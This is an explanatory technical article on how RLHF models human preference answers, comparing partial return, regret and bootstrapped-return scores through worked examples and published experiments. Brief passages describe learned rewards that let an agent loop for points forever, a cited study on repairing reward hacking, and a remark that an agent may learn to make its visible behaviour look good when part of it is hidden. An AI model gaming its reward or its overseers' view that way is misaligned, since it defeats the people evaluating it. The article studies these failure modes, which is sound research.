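# Modelling human stochasticity in learning from human feedback

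## Preference queries and where randomness enters them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a computer program to do tasks for which nobody can write down a formula for good behaviour. People compare two examples of the program's behaviour at a time and pick the better one. Software fits a numerical score to their choices and trains the program to score higher. Companies that build chatbots use RLHF to make replies more helpful and less toxic. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) also lists uses in robotics, games and image generation.

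Before software can learn from an answer such as "I prefer the left clip", its designers have to assume what the answer means. The person may mean that the left clip had a better outcome, that the program made better decisions in it, or that things looked promising when it stopped. The person may also have pressed the wrong key. Under different assumptions, the same answers produce different scores, and therefore different behaviour.

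### From behaviour to a fitted reward

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set out the loop that most later work copies. A policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, acts in an environment and produces long recordings. Software cuts short stretches of states and actions, called segments, from the recordings and asks a person to compare them in pairs. Each request for a comparison is a preference query. A neural network called the reward model learns to predict rewards that fit the answers so far, while the policy trains on the predicted reward. The improved policy then produces new recordings, and the loop repeats.

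In their experiments, each clip lasted one to two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds to answer an average query. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, a movement whose reward is hard to write by hand. Contractors could also call two clips equally good or decline to compare them, and declined queries were left out of the data. The reason to ask for comparisons is that they are easier than scores. In an example from *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, a rater who cannot tell whether a reply deserves 7.3 or 8.1 may still confidently pick the better of two replies.

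Language models go through the same steps with different material. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard sequence. Developers first train the model to imitate good replies, then fit a reward model to people's comparisons of two replies to the same prompt, and finally train the language model to score well on that reward, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point. Many of these methods treat the prompt as the state and the entire reply as a single action. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fits the language model directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

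### States, actions and values

A self-driving taxi at a junction illustrates the remaining terms. The *state* is the taxi's situation, such as being at this junction at eight in the morning in light traffic. An *action* is something the taxi can do there, such as joining the motorway or turning into the side streets. The environment then moves it to a new state, partly by chance. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, for instance a 0.9 probability of joining the motorway here. The *reward* is a number assigned to each step, in this case −1 for every minute on the road. The *return* is the sum of rewards along a trip, so a 20-minute trip has a return of −20. *Discounting* shrinks rewards that come later. With a discount factor of 0.9 per minute, a reward of −1 two minutes ahead counts as −0.81. Christiano and colleagues used no discounting within clips, which amounts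 to assuming that the viewer does not care when things happen in a clip.

Now suppose the motorway takes 10 minutes on nine days out of ten and 40 minutes on the tenth, when there is an accident, while the side streets always take 20. The *action value* Q is the expected return from taking a certain action and following some policy afterwards. With a competent driver, Q is −13 for the motorway and −20 for the side streets. The *state value* V is the expected return from a state when the policy also makes the first choice. At the junction, V is −13 for a policy that always takes the motorway and −16.5 for one that chooses either route with equal probability. Both V and Q depend on the policy, and much of the disagreement about human preferences starts with which policy to assume.

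### The logistic choice model

To connect rewards with answers, a designer first gives each segment a score. The usual score is the partial return, the sum of rewards inside the segment with nothing added for what follows; Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, found this assumption in nearly all the recent work they reviewed. A perfectly consistent person would pick the higher score every time. Since real people don't, the model makes the probability of preferring A to B a smooth function of the score difference:

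P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · [score(A) − score(B)]))

This is the logistic choice model, also called the Bradley-Terry or Boltzmann model. The multiplier β is the rationality coefficient. With a score difference of 1, the probability of choosing the higher-scoring clip is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73, when β = 1, and about 0.993 when β = 5. At β = 0 it is 0.5 whatever the clips show. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, point out that as β grows without limit, each answer becomes a hard constraint that the chosen clip must have at least as much reward as the other. A single mistaken answer could then rule out the true reward.

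Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the formula by assuming that a person perceives the scores as score(A) + ε_A and score(B) + ε_B, where ε_A and ε_B are independent random errors. The person chooses A when the first sum is larger, which happens when ε_B − ε_A is smaller than score(A) − score(B). If both errors follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, their difference follows the logistic distribution, and the chance that it falls below the score gap is the formula above with β = 1. Larger errors flatten the curve that relates the chance of choosing A to the score gap. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives the errors an adjustable scale τ, and β is then 1/τ.

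Nobody derived the Gumbel shape from measurements of people's errors on these tasks. Kaufmann and colleagues cite the simple closed formula it gives as a particularly compelling reason for its popularity. Jeon and colleagues offer a more principled defence. If a person falls short of the best available reward by a set amount on average, the resulting distribution over choices is the maximum-entropy one, which adds the fewest assumptions beyond that shortfall. A larger shortfall means a smaller β.

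Fitting the reward to the answers means minimising the cross-entropy loss, a sum over all queries:

loss = −Σ [μ_A · log P(A preferred to B) + μ_B · log P(B preferred to A)]

Here μ_A is 1 and μ_B is 0 if the person chose A, μ_A is 0 and μ_B is 1 if the person chose B, and both are one half for a tie. If the model gives A a probability of 0.73, the query adds 0.31 to the loss when the person picks A and 1.31 when the person picks B. Minimising the total loss finds the reward under which the observed answers were most probable. The model is a binary logit, which economists use as the standard model of a choice between two options. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats it this way, with segments as the alternatives.

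The loss depends only on β times the difference between two scores. Adding 100 to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so, as Liu and colleagues stress, the data can identify differences in reward but not its absolute level. Halving β and doubling every reward also leaves the loss unchanged, which is why Knox and colleagues keep β at 1 in most of their work. Estimating β separately requires outside information, such as answers to queries where the reward is already known.

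When one clip is obviously better, the plain formula puts the chance of a wrong answer near zero, but people press wrong keys on easy questions too. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers uniformly at random. For a score gap of 10, one answer favoring the lower-scored clip adds 10 to the loss under the plain formula but only about 3 under theirs, so a mistaken answer affects the learned reward much less.

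### Three ways to get the same odd answer

In the junction example, suppose a person watches two whole trips, one by motorway and one through the side streets, and prefers the side streets. This is surprising because, on the figures above, the motorway saves seven minutes on average. Chance could have produced the answer at any of three points.

- **The environment's transitions.** It was the tenth day. The taxi met the accident and needed 40 minutes, and the person correctly preferred the trip that took 20.
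- **The behaviour policy's actions.** The road was clear, but an early version of the software was driving, one that still picks some actions at random. It missed the exit and took 25 minutes. The turn at the junction was right, the driving afterwards was bad, and the person again answered correctly.
- **The person's answer.** The motorway trip took 10 minutes and the person misread the clock. Put the same query to the same person tomorrow and the answer may well be different. This randomness, with the query held fixed, is choice noise.

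Depending on the case, a good learning method would attribute the outcome to the traffic, attribute it to the driver, or give the answer little weight. The label alone does not show which case applies. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, consider archives of recordings from many policies, with no note of which policy made each one. Suppose the training method assumes that one excellent driver made them all. When trips start alike but end differently, it will then attribute the difference to traffic, an error they call likelihood mismatch.

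Text generation is simpler in one respect. The next state is just the prompt plus the words the model has written, so the environment adds no randomness. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore sets aside the confusion between traffic and driver. The model still samples its words at random, and people still choose inconsistently.

Published agreement rates don't directly show how much annotators waver. Kaufmann and colleagues report that researchers on a summarisation project agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and that labellers on an instruction-following project agreed on 72.6%, after a screening that favoured labellers who agreed with the researchers. (The match with the 0.73 above is a coincidence, since two people who each chose A with that probability would agree only 61% of the time.) These rates mix choice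 noise with settled differences of taste. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two reasonable annotators may disagree. One of them may like longer replies, for example, or confident ones. Isolating choice noise requires asking the same person the same questions twice and measuring how often the answers match, which is called test-retest agreement.

Human error is also often biased in a particular direction, unlike the ε in the derivation. In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) object to modelling people as noisy but unbiased, and argue that feedback depends on who gives it, the setting, and how that person's knowledge and energy change over time. Some test suites model more than β. The simulated teachers in *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark by Kimin Lee and colleagues, can give extra weight to the last moments of a clip, skip queries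 where neither clip is much good, and flip their answers with a fixed probability. Lindner and El-Assady welcome this but note that these behaviours are not based on human data.

### Which policy an answer is about

Four policies can be in play in a single query, and they need not be the same.

- The **behaviour policy** produced the segment. In the loop of Christiano and colleagues it is whatever version of the program was running at the time. With language models, according to *From Approximation to Emergence*, the rejected reply may come from the same policy as the chosen one, an earlier checkpoint, a deliberately adversarial generator, or a human writer.
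- The **optimal policy** earns the most expected reward under the person's true reward function. It takes the motorway and does not miss the exit. During training nobody has a copy of it.
- The **continuation policy** is the one that the designer assumes the person to imagine acting after the segment ends. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, give the example of chess: someone who cares only about winning will judge a few moves by how the rest of the game seems likely to go. What the person imagines includes the workings of the environment, and it can be wrong.
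- The **learned policy** is the one that training is producing now.

The four may be close together late in a successful training run, but early on they are far apart, and the difference matters. Suppose both clips stop a minute after the junction. Their partial returns are both −1, so the standard score favours neither. A viewer who imagines a competent driver from there on expects 13 minutes by motorway against 20 through the side streets, and prefers the motorway clip. A viewer who has watched this taxi miss its motorway exit every time, which adds 15 minutes, expects 28 against 20 and prefers the side-street clip. The viewers disagree even though they want the same thing and neither makes an error.

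The first question is which policy a person's answer is about. Knox and colleagues, for example, propose scoring a segment by its regret, which is roughly how far its decisions fall short of the optimal policy's. The second question is whether modelling the randomness in people's answers improves the learned reward or policy, compared with ignoring it or assuming a fixed amount.

By default, the standard pipeline scores a segment by its partial return, or a reply by its reward, so the score does not depend on a policy. It uses the logistic choice model with β fixed at 1 for every person and query.

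## Judging outcomes or judging decisions

Partial return gives the same score to the two taxi clips that stop a minute after the junction, so a model based on it predicts that even a viewer who thinks ahead is equally likely to prefer either one. The regret score that Knox and colleagues proposed in 2022 instead measures how far a clip's decisions fall short of the best ones available, assuming that the optimal policy takes over after each action. Later researchers have adopted, amended and disputed the idea.

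### From partial return to regret

Knox and colleagues illustrate a problem with partial return using two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car is speeding towards the wall but has not hit it when the clip ends. In the other, the car is about to crash but escapes with a scrape. Only the second clip includes a penalty, for the scrape, so the first has the higher partial return even though its car is about to crash. The same problem arises in chess, go and football, because the reward stays constant until the game ends.

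In a task without chance, regret repairs this by adding the value of where the clip begins and where it ends:

regret = V*(start) − [partial return + V*(end)]

V* is the state value under the optimal policy. The bracket is the best total still achievable after the clip's actions, and V*(start) is the best total that was achievable before them. For example, if a robot receives a reward of −1 for every step and starts six steps from its goal, V*(start) is −6. Walking two steps gives a partial return of −2, whether the robot moves towards the goal or away from it. If it moves towards the goal, the bracket is −2 − 4 = −6 and the regret is 0. If it moves away, the bracket is −2 − 8 = −10 and the regret is 4.

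With chance in the environment, this formula can give a good decision a higher regret than a bad one, simply because the good decision met bad luck. Knox and colleagues therefore remove the luck from each step. For an action a in state s that earns reward r and leads to state s′, the luck is the gap between how things turned out and how they would turn out on average:

luck = [r + V*(s′)] − Q*(s, a)

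Here Q* is the action value under the optimal policy. Adding the luck to the step's deterministic regret, V*(s) − [r + V*(s′)], cancels the bracket and leaves V*(s) − Q*(s, a). The regret of a whole clip is the sum over its steps:

regret = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)]

The actual outcome no longer appears. Each term is the negated optimal advantage of the action, so a clip of only optimal actions has a regret of 0 and any other clip has a positive regret. The logistic choice model stays the same, with negative regret as each clip's score.

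The two models agree in the special case where both clips start in the same state, run until the task is over and involve no chance. V*(start) then cancels and V*(end) is zero, which leaves only the difference in partial returns.

### A gamble that pays off

Suppose an agent chooses between a gamble and a safe action, and the task then ends. The gamble gives a reward of −20, plus 100 with probability 0.1, so its expected reward is 0.1 × 100 − 20 = −10. The safe action gives a reward of 5, so it is optimal and V* is 5.

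| Clip | Partial return | Regret, deterministic formula | Regret, luck removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble, won | 80 | −75 | 15 |
| Gamble, lost | −20 | 25 | 15 |
| Safe action | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The winning gamble has a partial return of 80, compared with 5 for the safe action. Both the winning and losing gambles have a regret of 15, which is worse than the safe action's 0. With β at 0.1, a person who judges by partial return picks the winning gamble over the safe action 99.9% of the time and the losing gamble 8% of the time, while a person who judges by regret picks either gamble 18% of the time. The deterministic formula ranks the three clips in the same order as partial return because it still counts the luck of the outcome.

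A learner should interpret the answer "I prefer the clip where the gamble won" according to whether the person judges outcomes or decisions. If they judge outcomes, the answer is correct and the learner can conclude that 80 is better than 5, but if they judge decisions, the answer is a mistake. The same is true of the taxi accident. The motorway was the right choice even on the day of the accident, so its regret at the junction is 0, compared with 7 for the side streets. A regret learner therefore treats the preference for the side-street trip as choice noise.

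This can go badly wrong if people are judging outcomes. For example, an action might pay 10 nine times in ten and lose 200 otherwise, for an average of −11. People who compare outcomes will prefer it to a safe 5 in about nine comparisons out of ten. A regret learner has to give the action the same score whatever its outcome, and the score that best fits those answers makes the action look like a better decision than the safe 5.

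### What the regret model asks of people

Knox and colleagues concede three assumptions. They keep the logistic choice model, which they defend only as common in economics and psychology. They assume that people can tell optimal from suboptimal behaviour when they see it, which they say will hold less well where the person has less expertise. They also assume that people prefer a good decision to a bad one that happened to turn out well.

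The assumption about expertise is demanding, because someone watching a robot arm or a chess engine may not know what the best move was. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) accepts the criticism of partial return but objects to regret because a person who does not know the optimal policy cannot meaningfully estimate a clip's distance from it. It assumes instead that the person only extrapolates the behaviour on screen, for example by expecting an agent heading for its goal to keep going.

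Knox and colleagues themselves doubt that everyone judges decisions rather than luck. They suspect that people can do either, and that training or the wording of the interface can influence which they do. For people who judge by what happened, they suggest using the deterministic formula even in a task with chance, because it includes the start and end values without removing the effect of luck.

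### The delivery experiment

Knox and colleagues built a small delivery game to find out which score describes people better. A van moves one cell at a time on a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination gives a reward of +50 and hitting a sheep gives −50, and either event ends the game. An ordinary road cell gives −1 and a brick cell −2. A roadblock subtracts 1 more, and a coin adds 1. The researchers wanted bad driving to be easy to spot and the best route to be hard to work out from most cells. This made the test somewhat unfavourable to regret, since people would not always recognise optimal behaviour.

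They recruited 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants first learned the game by playing it, with the rewards described as dollars gained and lost. They then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, each three moves long. They could choose the left clip, the right clip, "same" or "can't tell", and the researchers discarded the "can't tell" answers. The researchers also removed 58 people who did poorly on a quiz about the rules and 35 more who at least once preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it. That left 50 people and 1,812 preferences over 1,245 distinct pairs.

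Because the researchers had set the rewards, they could calculate both scores for every clip and see which one better predicted the answers. They fitted a single scale factor for each model, which amounts to estimating β, on nine tenths of the data. They then measured the cross-entropy loss on the remaining tenth, where a lower loss means better predictions. They did this ten times, holding out a different tenth each time.

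| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.693 |
| Partial return | 0.620 |
| Regret | 0.573 |
| Free weights on the three parts of regret | 0.548 |

The regret model's loss is 0.120 lower than a coin flip's, and the partial return model's is 0.073 lower. None of these models predicts people very well. Regret's loss of 0.573 means that it assigned a probability of about 56%, as a geometric average, to the answer the person actually gave, compared with 54% for partial return. Some of that shortfall is unavoidable, because any model's loss on a "same" answer is at least 0.693. The researchers also deliberately picked many pairs on which the two models disagree. This makes the test sharper, but the difference could well be smaller on randomly chosen clips.

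The last row of the table shows where people departed from both models, using a formula that could weight the start value, the partial return and the end value freely. With the weight on partial return scaled to 1, the best fit was −0.53 for the start value and 0.94 for the end value. The regret model has weights of −1 and 1 for these values, and the partial return model has 0 and 0. So people cared about where a clip left the van almost as much as about the money earned on the way, but they adjusted for its starting position only about half as much as the regret model predicts. A simpler check also showed that position mattered. Among pairs whose partial returns differed by a fixed amount, people still tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's position more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3.

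Knox and colleagues also added a constant chance of a random answer to each model. Christiano and colleagues had set this chance at 10%, but Knox and colleagues fitted it to the data. Adding it made no difference to any model's loss on these data, although describing what people were judging had helped.

#### What the learned rewards were worth

A better model of people matters mainly if it leads to better policies. Knox and colleagues divided the human answers into equal batches and learned a reward from each batch under each model. They then computed the best policy for each learned reward and measured how much it earned under the true reward. On their scale, a random policy scores 0 and an optimal policy scores 1, and they count anything above 0.9 as near optimal.

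Learning under regret is difficult because V* and Q* change every time the learner adjusts its estimate of the reward, and solving the whole task again after each adjustment would be too slow. The researchers prepared a library of policies in advance and recorded how often each one would encounter each reward feature, such as a coin or a brick cell. The value of a library policy under any candidate reward is then a weighted sum of those counts, and the highest value in the library approximates V*. They removed any policy that was optimal for the true reward, so that the library would not already contain the answer. This method was still slower than learning from partial return, and its loss fluctuated during training.

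With batches of about 180 answers or more, both models always produced near-optimal policies, although the regret model's policies usually earned slightly more. With batches of roughly 18 to 90 answers, the regret model produced near-optimal policies more often. The difference in earnings was statistically significant at about 36 and 90 answers per batch but not at 18 (p = 0.076). In this small game, the regret model's main practical advantage was needing fewer answers.

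That comparison includes data collected to help partial return. In the first round, of 1,437 answers, both clips in a pair always contained the same number of moves before the game ended. Such pairs cannot reveal a constant added to every move's reward, so fitting partial return to them could not establish whether an extra move cost or earned money. The policy learned with partial return from all of these answers scored −12.7, far worse than random driving, while the one learned with regret scored 0.999. The researchers then gathered a second round that included clips in which the game ends early. (They give its size as 311 answers, which leaves 64 of the 1,812 unexplained.) Removing only the pairs with early endings lowered partial return's score to −12.7 again. Partial return therefore needs such clips, or some other fix, in any task that can end early.

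The learned rewards also generalised to 100 other grids with the same reward rules. There, the regret model did better than the partial return model for some batch sizes and about equally well for the rest. With about 90 or 360 answers per batch, partial return failed to reach near-optimal behaviour roughly twice as often as regret.

#### Simulated answers and simulated luck

In the human game, a move always had the same result, so the data cannot show whether people would still judge a bad gamble unfavourably if it turned out well. Knox and colleagues did test gambles with simulated answers, using grids with risky cells that gave a high or a low reward with equal probability. They generated 3,000 answers from each model and learned a reward from those answers with the same model. Regret gave near-optimal policies on all ten grids in every condition. Partial return did so on all ten when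 the stakes were milder, but on none when a win added 1,000 and a loss subtracted 50. These runs measure how useful the answers would be if people followed each model, but do not test whether people follow them.

Regret's lead was smaller in simulations without chance. These used 100 random grids, and each model again learned from its own answers. With 30 answers, behaviour was near-optimal on 83 grids under regret and 73 under partial return. With 3,000 answers, the counts were 96 and 91.

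The researchers then generated answers with one model and learned from them with the other. Learning with partial return from regret-based answers worked better than the reverse. A designer who is unsure how people judge might therefore reasonably stay with partial return, even though it describes their judgments less well.

### Using an advantage as a reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines why the wrong model does so well. Suppose people judge by regret, but the software assumes they judge by partial return. The software fits a number to each step so that the sums over clips explain people's answers. Because the answers are based on regret, those sums are sums of optimal advantages, so the software learns an estimate of the optimal advantage. Its designers mistake this estimate for the reward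 and train a policy to maximise its total.

In the gamble example, the software would learn 0 for the safe action and −15 for the gamble, whether it won or lost. An agent that maximises these values still picks the safe action, even though they are not the true rewards. Knox and colleagues prove that this holds generally when the learned advantage is exact. In every state the best action has an advantage of 0 and all others are negative, so an agent can reach the highest possible total, 0, only by taking an optimal action at every step. The discount factor also stops mattering, because giving something up now cannot bring a gain later.

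Such a reward can even speed up training. The true reward for a delivery may arrive many moves after the decision that earned it, whereas the advantage penalises a wrong turn immediately. In tests on 100 tasks, Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, needed less experience with an advantage learned from 100,000 simulated preferences than with the true reward. But if the learned function is an advantage, this training is unnecessary, because an agent can take the action with the highest advantage in each state.

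#### When the mistake does harm

A learned advantage is never exact. Here too, people's answers barely constrain a constant added to every action's value, so the best action in a state may have a learned advantage of 1.5 or −1.5 instead of 0. This doesn't affect an agent that picks the highest-valued action, because the constant shifts all the values equally, but an agent that adds up the values over time can make serious mistakes.

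For the robot that loses 1 point per step, moving towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and moving away has an advantage of −2, one point for the step and one for the lost ground. Going back and forth therefore totals −2 per round, so the robot does better to finish. If every advantage is estimated 1.5 too high, the same round totals +1. The robot can then collect points forever by going back and forth, so it never reaches the goal. Errors in the other direction can make an agent end a task that it should continue.

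Knox and colleagues tested this explanation in 1,080 runs on 90 small grids. For each run they found the loop, a path that returns to its starting state, with the highest learned total. They predicted that an agent that sums the values would avoid finishing if this total was positive and would finish if it was negative. Summing the values gave different results from picking the highest one in 75 runs. They had correctly predicted the better method in 73 of those, and both methods were near optimal in the other two. But they could not say what determines whether a learned function has a loop with a positive total, so a designer cannot easily tell in advance whether an agent that sums the values will finish.

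The mistake therefore does little harm if the highest learned value in each state is 0 or close to it. Clips that continue past the end of the task help, because the software treats the finished task as a state where every step earns 0, which gives the other values a fixed reference point. On 30 grids, this moved the highest values closer to 0 at every size of training set, but not all the way. Manually subtracting each state's highest value from all the values in that state brings the highest to 0, and on the 90 grids this removed the difference between the two methods. Knox and colleagues still advise against it, because if people were judging by partial return after all, the subtraction could change which policy is optimal.

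All the answers in these experiments came from a simulated person who judges by regret. The experiments show how partial return could work well in practice despite describing people poorly, but they cannot show that this is why it does. This mismatch matters especially little for language models. Knox and colleagues point out that when training treats a whole reply as one action and looks for the highest-scoring reply, the same code runs whether its designers call the score a reward or an advantage.

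### Later use and newer human data

These two papers started a line of work that has mostly kept the criticism of partial return but changed the proposed replacement. Contrastive Preference Learning (2023) adopts regret under the optimal policy and learns a policy from it without a separate reward. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* applies regret to chains of reasoning, but there the behaviour policy acts after each step, so "regret" has a slightly different meaning.

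Regret is also hard to compute, even for researchers who think it describes people best. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, needed simulated human answers for tasks such as setting pandemic restrictions and dosing insulin. They accept the 2022 finding and say they should label short clips by regret, but they found this too difficult and computationally demanding with continuous states and actions. Instead, they compare total rewards over whole runs, where the start and end values are the same for both runs and cancel out. A learner then has to work out which moments in a long run made the difference, and an insulin run lasts 5,760 steps.

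The human evidence does not settle whether people judge decisions or outcomes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) separates regret, which judges decisions, from the change in expected return, which judges outcomes. The change in expected return is partial return plus V*(end) minus V*(start). This is the deterministic regret formula with its sign reversed, so it scores the winning gamble at 75 and the losing one at −25. Marklund and Van Roy's bootstrapped return is similar but uses the person's own estimate of the end value. In a task without chance, like the one in the 2022 study, regret and the change in expected return always rank clips the same way, so that study supports both equally.

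Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also collected new human preferences, but they tried to make people's answers fit a chosen model rather than find the model that best describes people. When they showed participants the calculated partial return or regret of each clip, or trained them to judge by one or the other, the answers came close to the chosen model. People can evidently judge by either measure when shown how. The participants in the 2022 study had practised the game and learned its payoffs in dollars before they compared any clips, and this preparation may partly explain their leaning towards regret.

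## What people expect to happen after the clip ends

Under the regret model, the optimal policy takes over when a clip ends. A viewer may instead imagine that the program they just watched stays in control, or that they take over themselves, and this can reverse their preference between clips.

Suppose two clips start at the same crossroads and earn nothing while they last. One stops at junction J1 and the other at junction J2. The road beyond J1 is fast but difficult, so a skilled driver earns 20 from there and a clumsy one earns 0. Beyond J2, either driver earns 10. With β at 0.1, the logistic choice model gives these predictions:

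| What the person imagines next | Worth of J1 | Worth of J2 | Chance of preferring J1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A skilled driver | 20 | 10 | 73% |
| A clumsy driver | 0 | 10 | 27% |
| Nothing (partial return) | 0 | 0 | 50% |

The first two people want the same thing, and neither has misjudged the roads. They differ only in their continuation policy. If a dataset contains equal numbers of each, J1 wins half the comparisons, and a designer could easily mistake their disagreement about what the driver will do next for choice noise.

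Regret cannot describe the second person's preferences. The J1 clip has a regret of 0 and the J2 clip has a regret of 10, so a regret learner can fit a steady preference for J2 only by changing the rewards, for example by overvaluing the road beyond J2.

### The bootstrapped return

Marklund and Van Roy leave the continuation open. They score a clip by its bootstrapped return:

score = partial return + V(last state)

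Here V is the person's estimate of the reward still to come, based on the policy they have in mind and their beliefs about the environment, which may be wrong. The first person's V is 20 at J1 and 10 at J2, while the second person's is 0 at J1 and 10 at J2, but both have the same reward function. The aim is to learn the reward and V separately, so that the reward captures the person's goal and V captures their forecast. In chess, for example, people often prefer clips in which the opponent loses a queen. That preference belongs in V because they only want to win.

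In their main example, a robot should reach a treasure quickly. In clip A it takes one step, to the left edge of a grid. In clip B it takes two steps and gets closer to the treasure. Each step gives a reward of −1, so A has the higher partial return (−1 versus −2), although most people would presumably prefer B. But a person prefers A if they wrongly believe that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right.

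For example, suppose the grid is a row of seven cells, with the robot in the second and a treasure worth 10 in the last. Clip A ends in the first cell and clip B in the fourth.

| The person's belief | V after A | Score of A | V after B | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The left edge is a wall | 4 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| The grid wraps around | 9 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Suppose the designers know that the edge is a wall, assume that the person knows it too, and interpret the preference for A as a judgement about regret. They would then infer a reward function with a large reward at the left edge, because that makes moving left the best decision in a walled grid. A robot trained on it would keep driving into the wall.

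With the bootstrapped return, another possible explanation is a high V at the left edge, and answers to other queries can confirm it. Treasure at the edge would count as a reward whenever the robot passed through, so the person would also favour clips that visit the edge and then leave. V counts only where a clip stops, so it cancels when two clips stop in the same cell, and the answer then depends on the rewards alone.

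#### Why the beliefs can be wrong

Marklund and Van Roy use two axioms to turn this into a theorem about futures that never end. They call a probability distribution over such futures a lottery.

- **Reward representation.** Some reward function describes the person's preferences between lotteries. The person prefers the higher expected return as the discount factor approaches 1. In effect they compare the average reward per step, and temporary gains only break ties.
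- **Alignment.** The person has one policy and one set of rules for the environment in mind. They prefer a clip exactly when they prefer the lottery that begins with it and continues under that policy and those rules.

Neither axiom requires the imagined policy to be good or the imagined rules to be true. By the Alignment Theorem, if both axioms hold, there is a reward function r and a value function V whose bootstrapped returns reproduce all the person's preferences between clips, and in any such pair, r ranks lotteries as the person does.

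To see why, let r̄ be the average reward per step that the person expects in the long run. After subtracting r̄ from every step, the total over an endless future is finite, and a clip is worth

Σ [r(s, a) − r̄] + V(last state)

The person's beliefs affect only V and the constant r̄. Every endless future loses the same r̄ at every step, so the ranking of futures stays the same. (In a task that can finish, a constant is dangerous, as the robot that went back and forth forever showed. Designers would have to apply it to the finished state as well, instead of assuming that the finished state earns 0.)

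The theorem requires that, in the future a person imagines, the long-run share of time spent in each state does not depend on where the clip stopped. This excludes someone who thinks one wrong turn would strand the taxi for good. It can also exclude someone who ignores the future and judges by partial return. To include that second person, Marklund and Van Roy add a fictitious state with zero reward and suppose that the person imagines every clip leading there.

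#### Learning two functions at once

The learning method is the usual one, except that the model produces both r and V and the score is the bootstrapped return. In a small environment, the model can be a table with one reward for each state-action pair and one value for each state. Because the method learns V directly from the answers, it avoids solving the task again whenever the reward estimate changes, which learning from regret requires.

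Marklund and Van Roy tested this on a 5 × 5 grid with two simulated people. Both wanted the robot to reach the top right corner and stay there, for a reward of 1 per step there and 0 elsewhere. Both expected it to move towards the corner 90% of the time and stand still otherwise. But one knew the grid had walls, while the other thought it wrapped around and so valued every corner highly. Each compared short random walks that stopped in different cells, and chose according to the bootstrapped return.

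The method recovered the shared reward from either person's answers. With rewards rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the method needed about 15,000 comparisons, a lot for 25 cells, to bring the typical error (the root mean squared error) down to 0.1. Guessing 0 in every cell would already give an error of only 0.2, because 24 of the 25 guesses would be right. At the three to five seconds per answer that Christiano and colleagues reported, one person would need between 12 and 21 hours to give 15,000 answers.

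Learning slowed further when the researchers multiplied the first person's V by 2, 4 or 8, because the forecast then outweighed the reward. Using only pairs of clips that ended in the same cell sped up learning, most of all when V was large. A designer who can choose the clips can therefore avoid much of the problem, though in a large environment two clips may rarely end in the same state.

#### When the learner assumes the wrong model

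Marklund and Van Roy also worked out what happens with unlimited data when people choose in one way and the learner assumes another. "Yes" means the learned reward is guaranteed to match the person's goals. For the two regret rows, they assume the learner knows how the environment works and require a match only in that environment.

| How the person chooses | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
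|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret, correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, wrong beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

In the top row, a learner that allows for V needs more data but is otherwise no worse off, because partial return is the bootstrapped return with V set to zero. A regret learner can make serious mistakes with the same answers. Suppose staying in a good state gives a slightly negative reward and moving to a bad state gives zero reward at first, but every step in the bad state gives a reward of −1. People who compare single steps by partial return prefer the move. A regret learner treats this preference as a judgement about the long run and sends the agent to the bad state.

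Partial return fails in the bottom row because it has no term for what the person expects to happen after the clip. Suppose one action earns 0 and another earns 0.5, but the first clip ends in a state worth 1 and the second in a state worth −1. The person prefers the first clip because its total is 1 and the second's is −0.5. If such pairs are common enough, the learner assigns the first action the higher reward, even if the person's forecasts were accurate.

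As the third row shows, if people judge by regret and believe that the grid wraps around, the learner still goes wrong when it assumes the bootstrapped return, because the false belief is already part of each step's score. So the method separates goals from beliefs only if people choose the way it assumes they do. The bootstrapped return makes no adjustment for the starting state, but in the delivery study by Knox and colleagues, people adjusted for it about half as much as regret does. Marklund and Van Roy suggest adding a term for the starting state, which would also cover the outcome version of regret.

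They also acknowledge that their model assumes the person has one fixed idea of how the environment works, although a real viewer may be unsure and may learn from the clip. The model requires the reward to depend on what the person can observe. If part of the agent's behaviour is hidden, the agent may learn to make the visible part look good.

### Expecting more of the same

Assmus and colleagues fix the continuation policy again, but at the behaviour policy instead of the optimal one. In SP3O, their training method from August 2026, a clip of L steps has the score

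score = discounted reward of the first L − 1 steps + γ^(L−1) · [Q(last state, last action) + ξ]

where γ is the discount factor, Q is the action value under the policy that made the clip, and ξ is the person's error in judging it. The error can be anything up to a limit ν. At the junctions, a person who has been watching a clumsy driver should prefer J2, and should switch to J1 once training has made the driver skilled. The same pair of clips can then get different answers at different stages of training, which matters for anyone who pools answers about different policies.

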